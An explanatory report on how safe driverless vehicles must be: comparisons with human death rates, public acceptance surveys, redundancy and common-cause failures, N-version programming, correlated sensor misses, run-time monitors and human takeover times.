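These tests cover only emergencies that other road users start, and leave out sensor failures. They also don't weight scenarios by how often they happen, so they can't produce a crash rate. A robotaxi could match NIEON in every group and still kill people through its own mistakes. Waymo tests for those separately. An assessor should also remember that Waymo designed the reference driver, chose the scenarios and built the system under test.

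"Competent and careful" can describe a driver model that brakes later than ordinary volunteers or one that no human can equal. Before accepting a claim that a system matches such a driver, a regulator should ask how quickly the modeled driver reacts and how often they look away.

### The human death rate per hour

To compare whole fleets, an operator needs a rate. In recent US figures, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. At an average speed of 30 mph, this comes to

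1.2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile × 30 miles per hour = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

or 3.6 deaths in ten million hours. Aviation regulators allow all the systems of an airliner together one catastrophic failure in ten million hours, so the figure for driving is about four times as high. It is also almost four times the European Commission's suggested limit for driverless vehicles.

British roads are much safer than American ones. Koopman and Widen report one death per 192 million miles in Britain, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at the same speed. A robotaxi that only matched the average American driver would be more than twice as deadly as the average British driver.

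The comparison with aviation is rough because the aviation limit covers only failures of the aircraft's systems, while the road figure includes deaths from every cause, such as drunkenness, ice and careless pedestrians. Against the 1960s total of one severe accident per million flight hours, driving looks better, with about a third as many deaths per hour as flying had accidents. But one airliner accident can kill hundreds of people, and an hour of flying covers much more distance. At 500 mph, one catastrophic failure in ten million hours is one in five billion miles. On US roads, somebody dies every 83 million miles, which is about 60 times as often. The hourly death rate on the road also depends on the assumed speed, and at 60 mph it would double.

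An average also hides large differences between roads. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the turnpike. They imagine a company that tests a new automated car on empty city streets in good weather and compares it with the average driver, who has a 12-year-old car, sometimes drives through snow on bad roads, and is occasionally drunk. The automated car could look safer in this comparison even if it drove worse than a person would in the same car and conditions.

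Safer equipment can have the same effect, which Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose automatic emergency braking makes a new car 30% safer than the old fleet, but switching on the self-driving feature increases the remaining risk by 20%. The car is still 16% safer than the old fleet, since 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, and its maker can advertise this even though owners would be safer driving it themselves. Something similar may already have happened with one driving-automation feature. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than off. The fairest benchmark is a person driving the same model of car on the same roads.

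Even a fair comparison is a poor guide to rare events that affect the whole fleet. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but all the robotaxis in a fleet may run the same software. One bad update, or a power cut that puts traffic lights out, could cause many crashes on the same day, even after years of excellent safety statistics.

The average driver may also be the wrong comparison. Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a robotaxi that is only as safe as a car is more dangerous per passenger-mile than public transport. A city where robotaxis mostly draw passengers off trains and buses should therefore compare them with public transport.

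### How much safer people want machines to be

In surveys, people usually want machines to be much safer than human drivers. In 2018, Liu and colleagues asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving or human-driven vehicles. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. For broad acceptance, the risk had to be about a hundred times lower than current traffic risk.

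Part of the explanation is that drivers tend to rate themselves as safer than average, so a vehicle that is only somewhat better than average doesn't seem like an improvement to them. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) found this in three studies with more than 4,500 participants, who also distrusted algorithms as such. Some of these drivers are overconfident, but many could be right about the average. If a small minority of drunk and reckless drivers cause a large share of deaths, most people are safer than the mean, and a sober driver can reasonably ask for more than a machine that beats it.

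Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports a December 2024 survey that avoided this problem by using the careful driver as its benchmark. The British consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK whether they would use an automated vehicle with a given level of safety:

| Compared with a competent and careful driver | Willing to use it |
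|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

A vehicle that only just met the standard in the British draft would therefore attract little more than a third of the public. On average, the same respondents guessed that 11,402 people had been killed or seriously injured on the roads in 2023, when the official number was 29,711. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for the widespread introduction of automated vehicles almost doubled if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than leave them unchanged. Modest safety gains can evidently increase support, even though people ask for large ones.

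The British government also commissioned six workshops with drivers and non-drivers in a city, a town and a rural area, reported in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Participants broadly accepted the careful and competent standard once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They described it in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and seldom in terms of casualty numbers. But when they discussed particular crashes, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them.

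The researchers recommended criteria that would set the standard at the level of "the very best drivers", but the government's draft only places it above the average. This difference could become a serious problem after a fatal crash, because people who expect the higher standard will feel misled when an official explains that a careful driver would have crashed too.

More publicity may not help. Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, cite a recent J.D. Power consumer study in which expectations of safety and transparency rose along with awareness of the technology. They think people are reacting to robotaxis that drive into floods or past stopped school buses, and crash statistics don't make those incidents less alarming.

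Families for Safe Streets, a campaign group founded by people whose relatives died or suffered serious injuries in traffic, has gone furthest in turning such demands into a rule. Its framework *Safety First, Always*, published in June 2026, sets two conditions for full commercial service. Rates of deaths, injuries and crashes must all be at least ten times lower than with human drivers, averaged across the places and conditions where the vehicles may operate. They must also be no higher than with human drivers in any single operating domain. In *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (Streetsblog USA, 2026), the group compares the usual benchmark to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt.

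Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a review by a contributor to the framework, argues that the tenfold condition is realistic because Waymo already meets it. Waymo's figures don't fully support this. The company reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, which is nearly 17 times better, but only 82% fewer crashes with any injury, which is between five and six times better. The framework requires a tenfold improvement for injuries as well.

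### The case for releasing vehicles early

Kalra and Groves, of the US research organisation RAND, argued in 2017 for a much lower threshold. They modelled road deaths under different policies and found that releasing vehicles once they are somewhat safer than human drivers saves more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their work popularised the idea that a 10% improvement is enough to justify release.

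As a simplified example, suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and automated vehicles take over a tenth of the miles. Developers need ten years to get from vehicles that are 10% safer to ones that are 90% safer. Releasing the vehicles when they are 10% safer saves 400 lives a year, or 4,000 over the ten years, even if all the improvement comes at the end. After that, early release and waiting until they are 90% safer both save 3,600 lives a year, so waiting never makes up those 4,000 lives. If experience on the road helps developers improve the vehicles faster, the advantage of early release grows.

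The argument depends on knowing that the vehicles are 10% safer. If they are in fact 10% more dangerous, early release causes 4,000 more deaths instead of preventing that many, and deaths are too rare for a developer to tell the difference beforehand. When Koopman and Widen wrote, each robotaxi company claimed perhaps one to three million miles. American drivers went about 74 million miles per death, so a company would probably have had no deaths either way. Crashes and injuries provide evidence sooner, but how well they predict deaths is uncertain.

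The calculation also leaves out the public's reaction. A scandal in the early years would cancel the gain of 4,000 lives if it later kept the much safer vehicles off the road for just over 13 months. Koopman and Widen point to a death during testing in 2018 as a sign of what hurried development can do. It happened long before the death rate for human drivers would have led anyone to expect one. Early deployment also raises a fairness problem, because the people whom immature vehicles kill are not the ones who benefit from better vehicles later.

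These objections count against deploying a system that is only 10% safer than human drivers, a margin nobody can verify in time. They have less force against a system that is clearly twice as safe. Delaying deployment also harms people, although nobody can identify them.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many lives could be lost by demanding a tenfold improvement. If autonomous vehicles drove a tenth of the miles, they would save 3,200 lives a year if they were five times safer than people, and 3,600 if they were ten times safer. Each year that a regulator holds back the fivefold system, 3,200 people die whom it would have saved. To make up for one such year, the rule would have to bring the tenfold system forward by eight years. Families for Safe Streets would reduce this loss by allowing supervised pilots at lower levels of improvement, such as twofold and fourfold. But a pilot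 covers far fewer miles than a full service, so much of the loss would remain. A tenfold improvement is a good goal for the industry, but it is too strict a condition for releasing a system already proven to be several times safer than people.

### When fewer deaths are not enough

Koopman and Widen agree that a machine should do no worse overall than comparable human drivers, but only as one of several conditions. A vehicle should also not transfer risk to vulnerable people or drive in a way that would be negligent in a human. Their other conditions cover industry safety standards, regulators' power to act on specific dangerous features, and ethics and fairness. Doing especially well on one condition doesn't make up for failing another.

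Koopman imagines a United States where every car is autonomous and road deaths have fallen from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman expects the public to find this intolerable, despite the 30,000 lives saved.

Most people would probably agree, but the example is persuasive partly because the problem looks easy to fix. The manufacturer could correct the software, or the operator could keep the cars away from schools. Nobody would have to choose between these children and the 30,000 people whom the cars save. The example supports a duty to fix a visible pattern of harm, whatever the cars' average safety record, but it doesn't show that a regulator should ban the cars if no fix exists.

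Koopman and Widen quote a less extreme but harder case from Goodall, in which an automated vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Rejecting it would mean 900 more deaths. One argument for rejecting it anyway is that the occupants chose to ride and get the benefit, while the pedestrians did neither. That is a good reason to give pedestrians extra protection, but it's less clear that it justifies ten occupant deaths for every pedestrian saved. An operator should at least have to try lower speeds and quieter routes before asking anyone to accept the trade.

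If a regulator applies the condition that "no group may be worse off" to every group, and divides road users finely enough, some group will always look worse off by chance. Changing Lanes makes the same objection to the rule that vehicles may never be worse than humans in any operating domain. In a district where robotaxis drive five million miles a year, human drivers at the US average would cause 0.06 deaths over the same distance. A single death in the first year, which could be bad luck, would put the robotaxis at about 17 times the human rate. Changing Lanes proposes judging each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations, which are common enough to count, with minimum sample sizes agreed in advance. The same approach would work for groups of people. The British draft is also more flexible than a flat ban, since it says vehicles should avoid a "disproportionate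 increase in risk to any group of road users".

The condition about negligence is easier to defend. A person who runs a red light and kills somebody can't escape liability by pointing to 30 years of careful driving. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but whose remaining victims all die because its vehicles roll through stop signs. The vehicles could easily prevent those deaths by stopping properly, so the good average doesn't excuse them. Koopman allows a vehicle to break a rule when a reasonable driver would. He would judge it by whether it could reasonably have avoided the crash, even if someone else was legally to blame. A robotaxi would fail that test if it had time to stop for another car running a red light and didn't.

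The average crash rate still matters. Koopman also imagines a city in which every car drives like a typical 18-year-old. The cars have no specific defect that an investigator could find and no bias against any group, but they miss subtle warnings and rely too much on their quick reactions. A regulator who looked only for defects would have no reason to recall them, even though the roads could be more dangerous than before. Only a comparison of overall crash rates would reveal the problem.

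## Deciding how many failures the system must survive

A crash rate describes a whole fleet over millions of miles, but engineers also have to decide what a single vehicle should do in the seconds after a part breaks. Even if a brake controller fails only once in 10,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each run 12 hours a day would average more than one failure a day.

### Stopping or carrying on

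A fail-safe system responds to a fault by going into a harmless state, usually a stop, while a fail-operational system keeps working. Fail-safe designs are simpler and cheaper, but they need somewhere safe to stop.

A train can stop almost anywhere. The rails hold it in place, the signals keep the next train away, and ordinary air brakes come on automatically when they lose pressure. A burning train in a tunnel is an exception and should get to a station if it can. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so something has to control it until it is on the ground, and the nearest runway may be three hours away. A car is more like a train, but it still has to steer and brake for several seconds to get out of traffic.

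How long a backup has to last matters as much as how often it fails. Suppose the main computer fails and its backup breaks down once in 10,000 hours. If a robotaxi needs ten seconds to pull over, the chance that the backup fails in that time is about one in 3.6 million. On an aircraft three hours from a runway, it is about one in 3,300. That is a good reason to give an airliner a third computer even if a car can manage with two.

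### What a second channel is worth

A channel is a set of parts that can do the task without help, such as a computer with its own power supply and brake controller. Suppose two channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ per hour, and their failures are independent. The probability that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or once in 100 million hours. The second channel appears to have made the system 10,000 times as reliable.

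Some events disable both channels at once, however. Water can get into both controllers, or a mechanic can fit the same wrong part twice. If 5% of failures have a common cause like this, both channels fail together at a rate of

0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

or five times in a million hours. Independent failures add only about one in 100 million, so they hardly count. The second channel has gained a factor of 20, not 10,000. A third identical channel would barely help, because the common cause would disable it too. Reducing the share of common-cause failures from 5% to 1% would make the system almost five times as reliable, so separate cables and power supplies are often a better investment than another copy of the same computer.

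The calculation also assumes that somebody notices a broken channel within the hour. Suppose the backup can fail silently and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours. When the main channel fails, the backup will have gone an average of 500 hours since its last test, so there is a 5% chance that it is already broken. This raises the risk of losing both channels as much as the common cause did.

The system also has to handle disagreements between channels. If two channels give different answers, comparing them shows that one is wrong but not which one. A train can simply brake whenever they disagree, which at these failure rates means a stop about once every 5,000 hours. A system that can't stop needs a third channel so that the two healthy ones can outvote the faulty one, an arrangement called two-out-of-three voting.

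| Arrangement | After one fault | Loss of control per hour, independent failures | Loss of control per hour, 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | Fails | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Main channel and backup | Backup takes over, if something detects the fault | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two out of three | Healthy channels outvote the faulty one | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Voting among three channels is, in theory, slightly worse than a main channel with a perfect switch to its backup, because the failure of any of three pairs of channels can defeat it, rather than just one. Its advantage is that no channel has to diagnose itself. The voter needs to be extremely reliable, though, since every channel's answer passes through it.

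### One sensor on the 737 MAX

A backup component protects a function only if the function uses it. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but the original MCAS would act on a high reading from one without checking it against the other.

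On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the aircraft automatically trimmed its nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 wrongly read 59 degrees higher than the right one, and all 157 people on board died.

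Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but it didn't simulate a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore didn't have to cope with the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that a faulty sensor set off on the real flights. If Boeing had rated the hazard as catastrophic, the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor.

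Boeing had calculated the probability of two sensor faults occurring together. According to an excerpt in AirInsight from the Indonesian investigators' findings, the company treated the loss of one sensor and a false reading as independent events, and found the combination beyond "extremely improbable". That satisfied the requirements for the system that supplies air data to the pilots, but it was irrelevant to MCAS, which a single false reading could trigger.

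According to the FAA's (2020) review of the aircraft's return to service, the redesigned MCAS uses both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and must leave the pilots enough control to keep the aircraft level. A separate monitor compares the flight computers and shuts down false stabiliser commands. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but two are enough here because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. MCAS can therefore be fail-safe, although the aircraft as a whole can't.

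Comparing the two sensors could still miss a failure with a common cause. A workshop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor during an earlier repair, and nobody noticed. If a workshop made the same error on both sensors, their readings would match, but both would be wrong.

### Separately written programs

Two computers running the same program share its bugs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that hardware redundancy works because parts wear out independently, and that software design faults need not be independent. The obvious remedy is dissimilar design, in which separate teams write different programs for the same task and a voter takes the majority answer. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the best-known advocate of this "N-version programming", suggested that it could produce highly reliable software even from versions that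 had not gone through the usual verification.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million simulated inputs. Six programs never failed. On average, a program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9%. The programs failed together so often that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

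Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson's later *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. That is about 17 times fewer, close to the factor of 20 in the example with 5% common-cause failures. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on only about 1.5 inputs in a million (3 × 0.0007²).

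The programmers hadn't all made the same mistake. Many of the faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises the explanation that Eckhardt and Lee gave in 1985, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on 7% of those and on none of the others. Each program fails on 0.07% of all inputs, as in the experiment. Two programs whose failures were independent would both fail on about 0.5 inputs in a million. In fact, they both fail on

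0.01 × 0.07² = 4.9 × 10⁻⁵

or 49 in a million, which is 100 times as many. More generally, the probability that two programs both fail is p² + σ², where p is their average failure probability and σ² is the variance in difficulty between inputs. Keeping the teams apart doesn't remove σ².

Avizienis and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had measured casual classroom programming and had tested the programs too little. They also pointed to a later UCLA project with six programs, where only one pair was identical among the 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. They noted that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. The strongest evidence on their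 side came from a NASA project with 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was among its researchers.

Mark Joseph, another of the critics, made the better objection that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most of its programs make similar errors, because otherwise the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson count disagreement as failure, since the system then produces no usable answer. They are right about an aircraft's flight controls, but a train could brake whenever its programs disagreed, so Joseph's definition of failure is more useful for trains.

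Dissimilar programs are therefore worth having, but nobody should multiply their failure rates, because that assumes the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

AI coding tools have made dissimilar programs much cheaper to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models writing in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting in groups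 of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed, so reliability depended heavily on which programs were combined.

### Do neural networks miss the same things?

Perception software learns from examples, and separately trained networks can miss the same objects. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a network that used only cameras with one that used only lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, on the same 187,544 objects in recorded street scenes. The camera network missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar network missed 39.8%. If these misses were independent, about 21% of the objects would have been missed by both networks, but the actual figure was 31.2%.

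Distance explains part of the overlap, since faraway objects are hard for both sensors to detect, but the overlap remains at close range. Within 10 metres, the camera network missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar network missed 15.6%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 2.9% of objects, but both missed 5.2%. Adding lidar to the camera therefore reduced misses by a factor of 3.6 instead of 6.4. These were research networks scored on individual images, so their miss rates don't apply to a commercial robotaxi that watches an object for several seconds. The overlap is still a reason not to treat two sensors as independent channels.

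More capable models may not solve this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research that compared many pairs of AI models and found that their errors became more correlated as their capabilities improved.

Voting is also harder for perception than for a calculation with one right answer. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compare rules that accept an object if any detector reports it, if at least half do, or only if all do. The first rule misses the fewest pedestrians but also makes a car brake for more objects that don't exist. Requiring all detectors to agree has the opposite effect. No rule can recover an object that every detector missed, so the share of objects they all miss limits what voting can achieve. Engineers can measure that share before they choose a rule, and select the detectors whose mistakes overlap least.

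### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers can also use run-time assurance, in which a simple program overrules a complex one that is about to do something dangerous, instead of writing a second complex program. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace this approach to the "simplex architecture" of the late 1990s, in which a simple, trusted controller backed up a more capable but less trusted one. The current standard for aircraft, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was written mainly for drones and covers neural networks and other software that conventional methods can't certify.

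It works like this for a drone with a neural network as its pilot:

1. An input manager checks the incoming data for consistency, so that the other safety components don't rely on bad data.
2. The neural network, which the standard calls the complex function, flies the drone.
3. A safety monitor continuously checks whether the drone, the network's commands or both are getting too close to a limit.
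4. If so, a switch hands control to a recovery function, which might make the drone hover or land.
5. The monitor may give control back once the network's behaviour is acceptable again.

The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the limit. Suppose the drone flies at 20 m/s towards the edge of its permitted area, the monitor and switch need half a second to respond, and the drone can brake at 4 m/s². It will travel 10 metres before braking and another 50 while braking to a stop, so the monitor must intervene at least 60 metres from the edge. Under the ASTM standard, crossing the edge counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system, whatever the neural network did.

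Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the assurance level the task requires. If a function needs Level A, the strictest, all three need Level A too. The neural network doesn't need Level A, and its developers can update it after certification with less paperwork. In every condition where the network may fly, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer has to build it or remove those conditions from the operating domain.

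Run-time assurance is the best of these methods where engineers can state the danger as a simple limit, such as a minimum height above the ground. The train protection system that applies the emergency brake above a safe speed works the same way. A monitor is less effective when a network fails to detect a pedestrian, because the car's planned path looks safe if the monitor also registers an empty road. The monitor would need its own way to detect the pedestrian, which brings back the problem of shared blind spots.

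### What robotaxis and driverless trucks duplicate

Waymo gives its robotaxis a second computer that runs constantly in the background and brings the vehicle to a safe stop if it detects that the main one has failed. The car also has a full second braking system. The steering has a second motor with its own controller and power supply, and separate power sources feed each critical driving system. Two sets of motion sensors check each other, and either can take over. Independent collision-avoidance systems can slow or stop the car if the main system doesn't react to a pedestrian or vehicle, so they act much like a run-time monitor.

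Most of these backups are meant to stop the car safely, not to finish the trip. A heavy truck may need a backup that can drive for longer. If a truck at 65 mph is two miles from the next place where it can safely leave the road, it must keep driving for almost two minutes after the fault. Continental is developing a fallback system for the driverless trucks of the American company Aurora, which Continental (2024) describes as a specialised secondary computer that can keep driving until the truck reaches a safe position. It planned to start production in 2027.

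The truck itself needs backups too. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that Daimler's chassis for driverless trucks duplicates the brakes, steering, low-voltage power supply and communication network. Torc, Daimler's self-driving subsidiary, adds that the brakes have several electronic controllers and a compressed-air backup, and that the steering has several motors in case the electronics or hydraulics fail. The compressed-air backup should protect against failures with a common cause better than another electronic controller would, because a software bug or electrical fault is less likely to disable it.

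### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Companies agree much less about duplicating sensors. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars (Waymo, 2024). Waymo (2026) argues that lidar and radar can take over when rain, dirt or ice limits a camera's view, since lidar provides its own light and radar works in severe weather. A Waymo engineering executive also defended the mix of sensors as important for safety "under all conditions" (Mathews, 2025).

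Tesla's driving system relies only on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive by sight on roads designed for human eyes, and that extra sensors can make a car less safe because the software may be unable to determine which sensor is right when their readings conflict. Leaving out the extra sensors also makes each car cheaper, so a company can put more cars on the road.

Musk's worry about extra sensors has some support. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that systems combining cameras and lidar usually coped with a slightly misaligned camera, but a misaligned lidar was among the faults most likely to cause a safety violation. Strong light could also degrade both sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that calibration errors can misalign the sensors'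 measurements while each sensor still appears healthy, and that software faults can corrupt or delay data before the system combines it.

These findings are a reason to monitor calibration and to test combined systems with deliberate faults, but a weak reason to remove lidar. In Cao and colleagues' data, 22.4% of all objects showed up only in the lidar network's results, and 8.6% only in the camera network's. The camera did especially well with small objects, and was alone in detecting 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

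The number of sensors is a poor measure of redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging sensors by the capabilities and failure conditions they cover. Radar can confirm that something is ahead in fog, but it can't detect the colour of a traffic light if the camera fails. An operator that relies on cameras alone should have to show how its vehicles perform in glare, heavy rain and darkness, and keep them out of conditions they can't handle. If they crash as rarely as vehicles with lidar on the same roads, the lack of other sensors is no reason to refuse approval.

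### When the stopped vehicle is the hazard

Fail-safe design relies on a vehicle being safer once it has stopped. A robotaxi on a quiet side street usually is, but one that stops in a motorway lane just beyond a bend may be in more danger than before. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition*, stress that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available at the time and isn't necessarily safe.

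They list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop, from broken sensors and lost radio contact to flash ice and passengers who interfere with the controls. The right place to stop depends on the reason. A car with a failed lidar might drive slowly to the next exit, whereas one with failing brakes should stop as soon as it can.

The danger also depends on how often vehicles stop and how long they stay there. Suppose a robotaxi stops whenever its two computers disagree, which happens once in 5,000 hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. A fleet that runs 12,000 hours a day would have two or three such stops daily. If one stop in 2,000 led to a death, because another car hit the robotaxi or an ambulance couldn't get past, the rate would be

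2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 2,000 = 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

The stops alone would use up the European Commission's entire suggested limit for driverless vehicles. Making a system stop at the slightest doubt may therefore make it more dangerous. To reduce the risk, developers can make false alarms rarer, give vehicles enough working backups to reach a better place to stop, or get stranded vehicles moving sooner.

Failures can do much more harm when they share a cause. If a network outage stops 300 robotaxis at once, each may have stopped correctly by its own rules, but together they can block a city's main roads and keep fire engines from getting through. Testing one vehicle can't reveal this, so an operator should test what happens when much of its fleet stops together.

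Regulators have paid far more attention to how a vehicle stops after a failure than to what happens next. Kröger and Brettin find that EU, German, Swiss and US rules lack detailed requirements for returning the vehicle to traffic or taking it away for repair. The rules are just as vague about partial failures, such as the loss of one of two power supplies. A car in that state can still drive but may not survive another fault. The international standard ISO 23793-1 requires human involvement before a vehicle that has stopped after a failure resumes driving, so even a driverless car may wait in the road until a person works out what went wrong.

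## Deciding how far to rely on a human backup

A person can also be the backup. A test driver can grab the wheel, the owner of a level 3 car can take over on request, and a remote employee can tell a stranded robotaxi how to get around a skip. Engineers can treat each of these people as a second channel that sometimes fails. They help only if they can notice the problem in time and have the means to deal with it.

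The UN rules on driver assistance in EUR-Lex leave responsibility with the driver because the system never completely takes over the driving. This helps determine who is legally responsible for a crash, but it doesn't make the driver any more likely to prevent one.

### How long a takeover takes

A driver taking over from a machine must notice a warning or a danger, understand it, decide what to do, and act, which includes getting hands and feet back to the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long this takes, almost all done in driving simulators. Take-over time was measured from the warning or critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

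The results differ enormously. In one experiment, people braked an average of 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared. In another, which gave them a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds. An earlier review of 25 studies by Eriksson and Stanton found an average of about 3 seconds. It also found that people take longer when they have longer:

| Time available | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
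| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

A quick takeover isn't necessarily a good one. Another review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers with more time responded later but handled the situation better, and that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver. A third review concluded that 10 seconds seems adequate.

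Drivers in the 129 studies took over more slowly if they were holding a device, were looking away from the road, or got only a visual warning or none. They were also slower the first time they took over. This matters because volunteers in a simulator may take over several times in an afternoon, while the owner of a good automated car may not have done it for months.

Averages also hide the people most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind the 129-study analysis, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals can take much longer than the mean and that the analysis didn't measure how well people drove afterwards. If takeover times averaged 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 and followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 50 would need more than 7 seconds and about one in 400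 more than 10.

UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires the car to stay in control when the driver is slow to take over. After requesting a takeover, the car must keep driving, normally for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in that time. It must intensify the warning within four seconds, and it must blank any film or game on its built-in screens. It must also check beforehand that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If a crash is imminent, the car must brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

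Under these rules, the driver's main role is to take over so that the car does not have to stop on the motorway. This is a reasonable thing to ask of someone who was watching a film ten seconds earlier.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Supervisors who are supposed to watch all the time may get no warning that they need to step in. How closely they watch depends partly on how much they trust the machine.

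In *Humans and Automation* (1997), a review of experiments and accidents, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named three problems with how people use automation. **Misuse** is relying on automation too much, as crews of the US Patriot missile system did in 2003. **Disuse** is ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. **Abuse** is when managers and designers automate a task without considering how this will affect the remaining operators.

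Disuse can be reasonable from the supervisor's point of view. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm detects 99% of the dangerous ones but also goes off in 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 situations, it will sound 99 times when there is a real danger and 999 times when there is none. A supervisor who has learned that ten alarms in 11 are false will respond slowly even when the danger is real.

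John Lee and Katrina See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that designers should aim for trust that matches the automation's trustworthiness, rather than as much trust as possible. Trust should also change with the automation's abilities. A driver who trusts a car equally on a clear motorway and in heavy snow may have the right level of trust on average but too much in the snow. Lee and See recommend showing people the automation's past performance and making its workings simple enough to understand.

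In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable a diagnostic aid, such as an alarm, must be to improve people's performance. Using 35 results from 20 studies, they compared people who had an unreliable aid with people who had none. The benefit rose with the aid's reliability, and the fitted line crossed zero at about 70%. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it. Those with a heavy workload tended to depend on a bad aid anyway, because it left them free to do other things.

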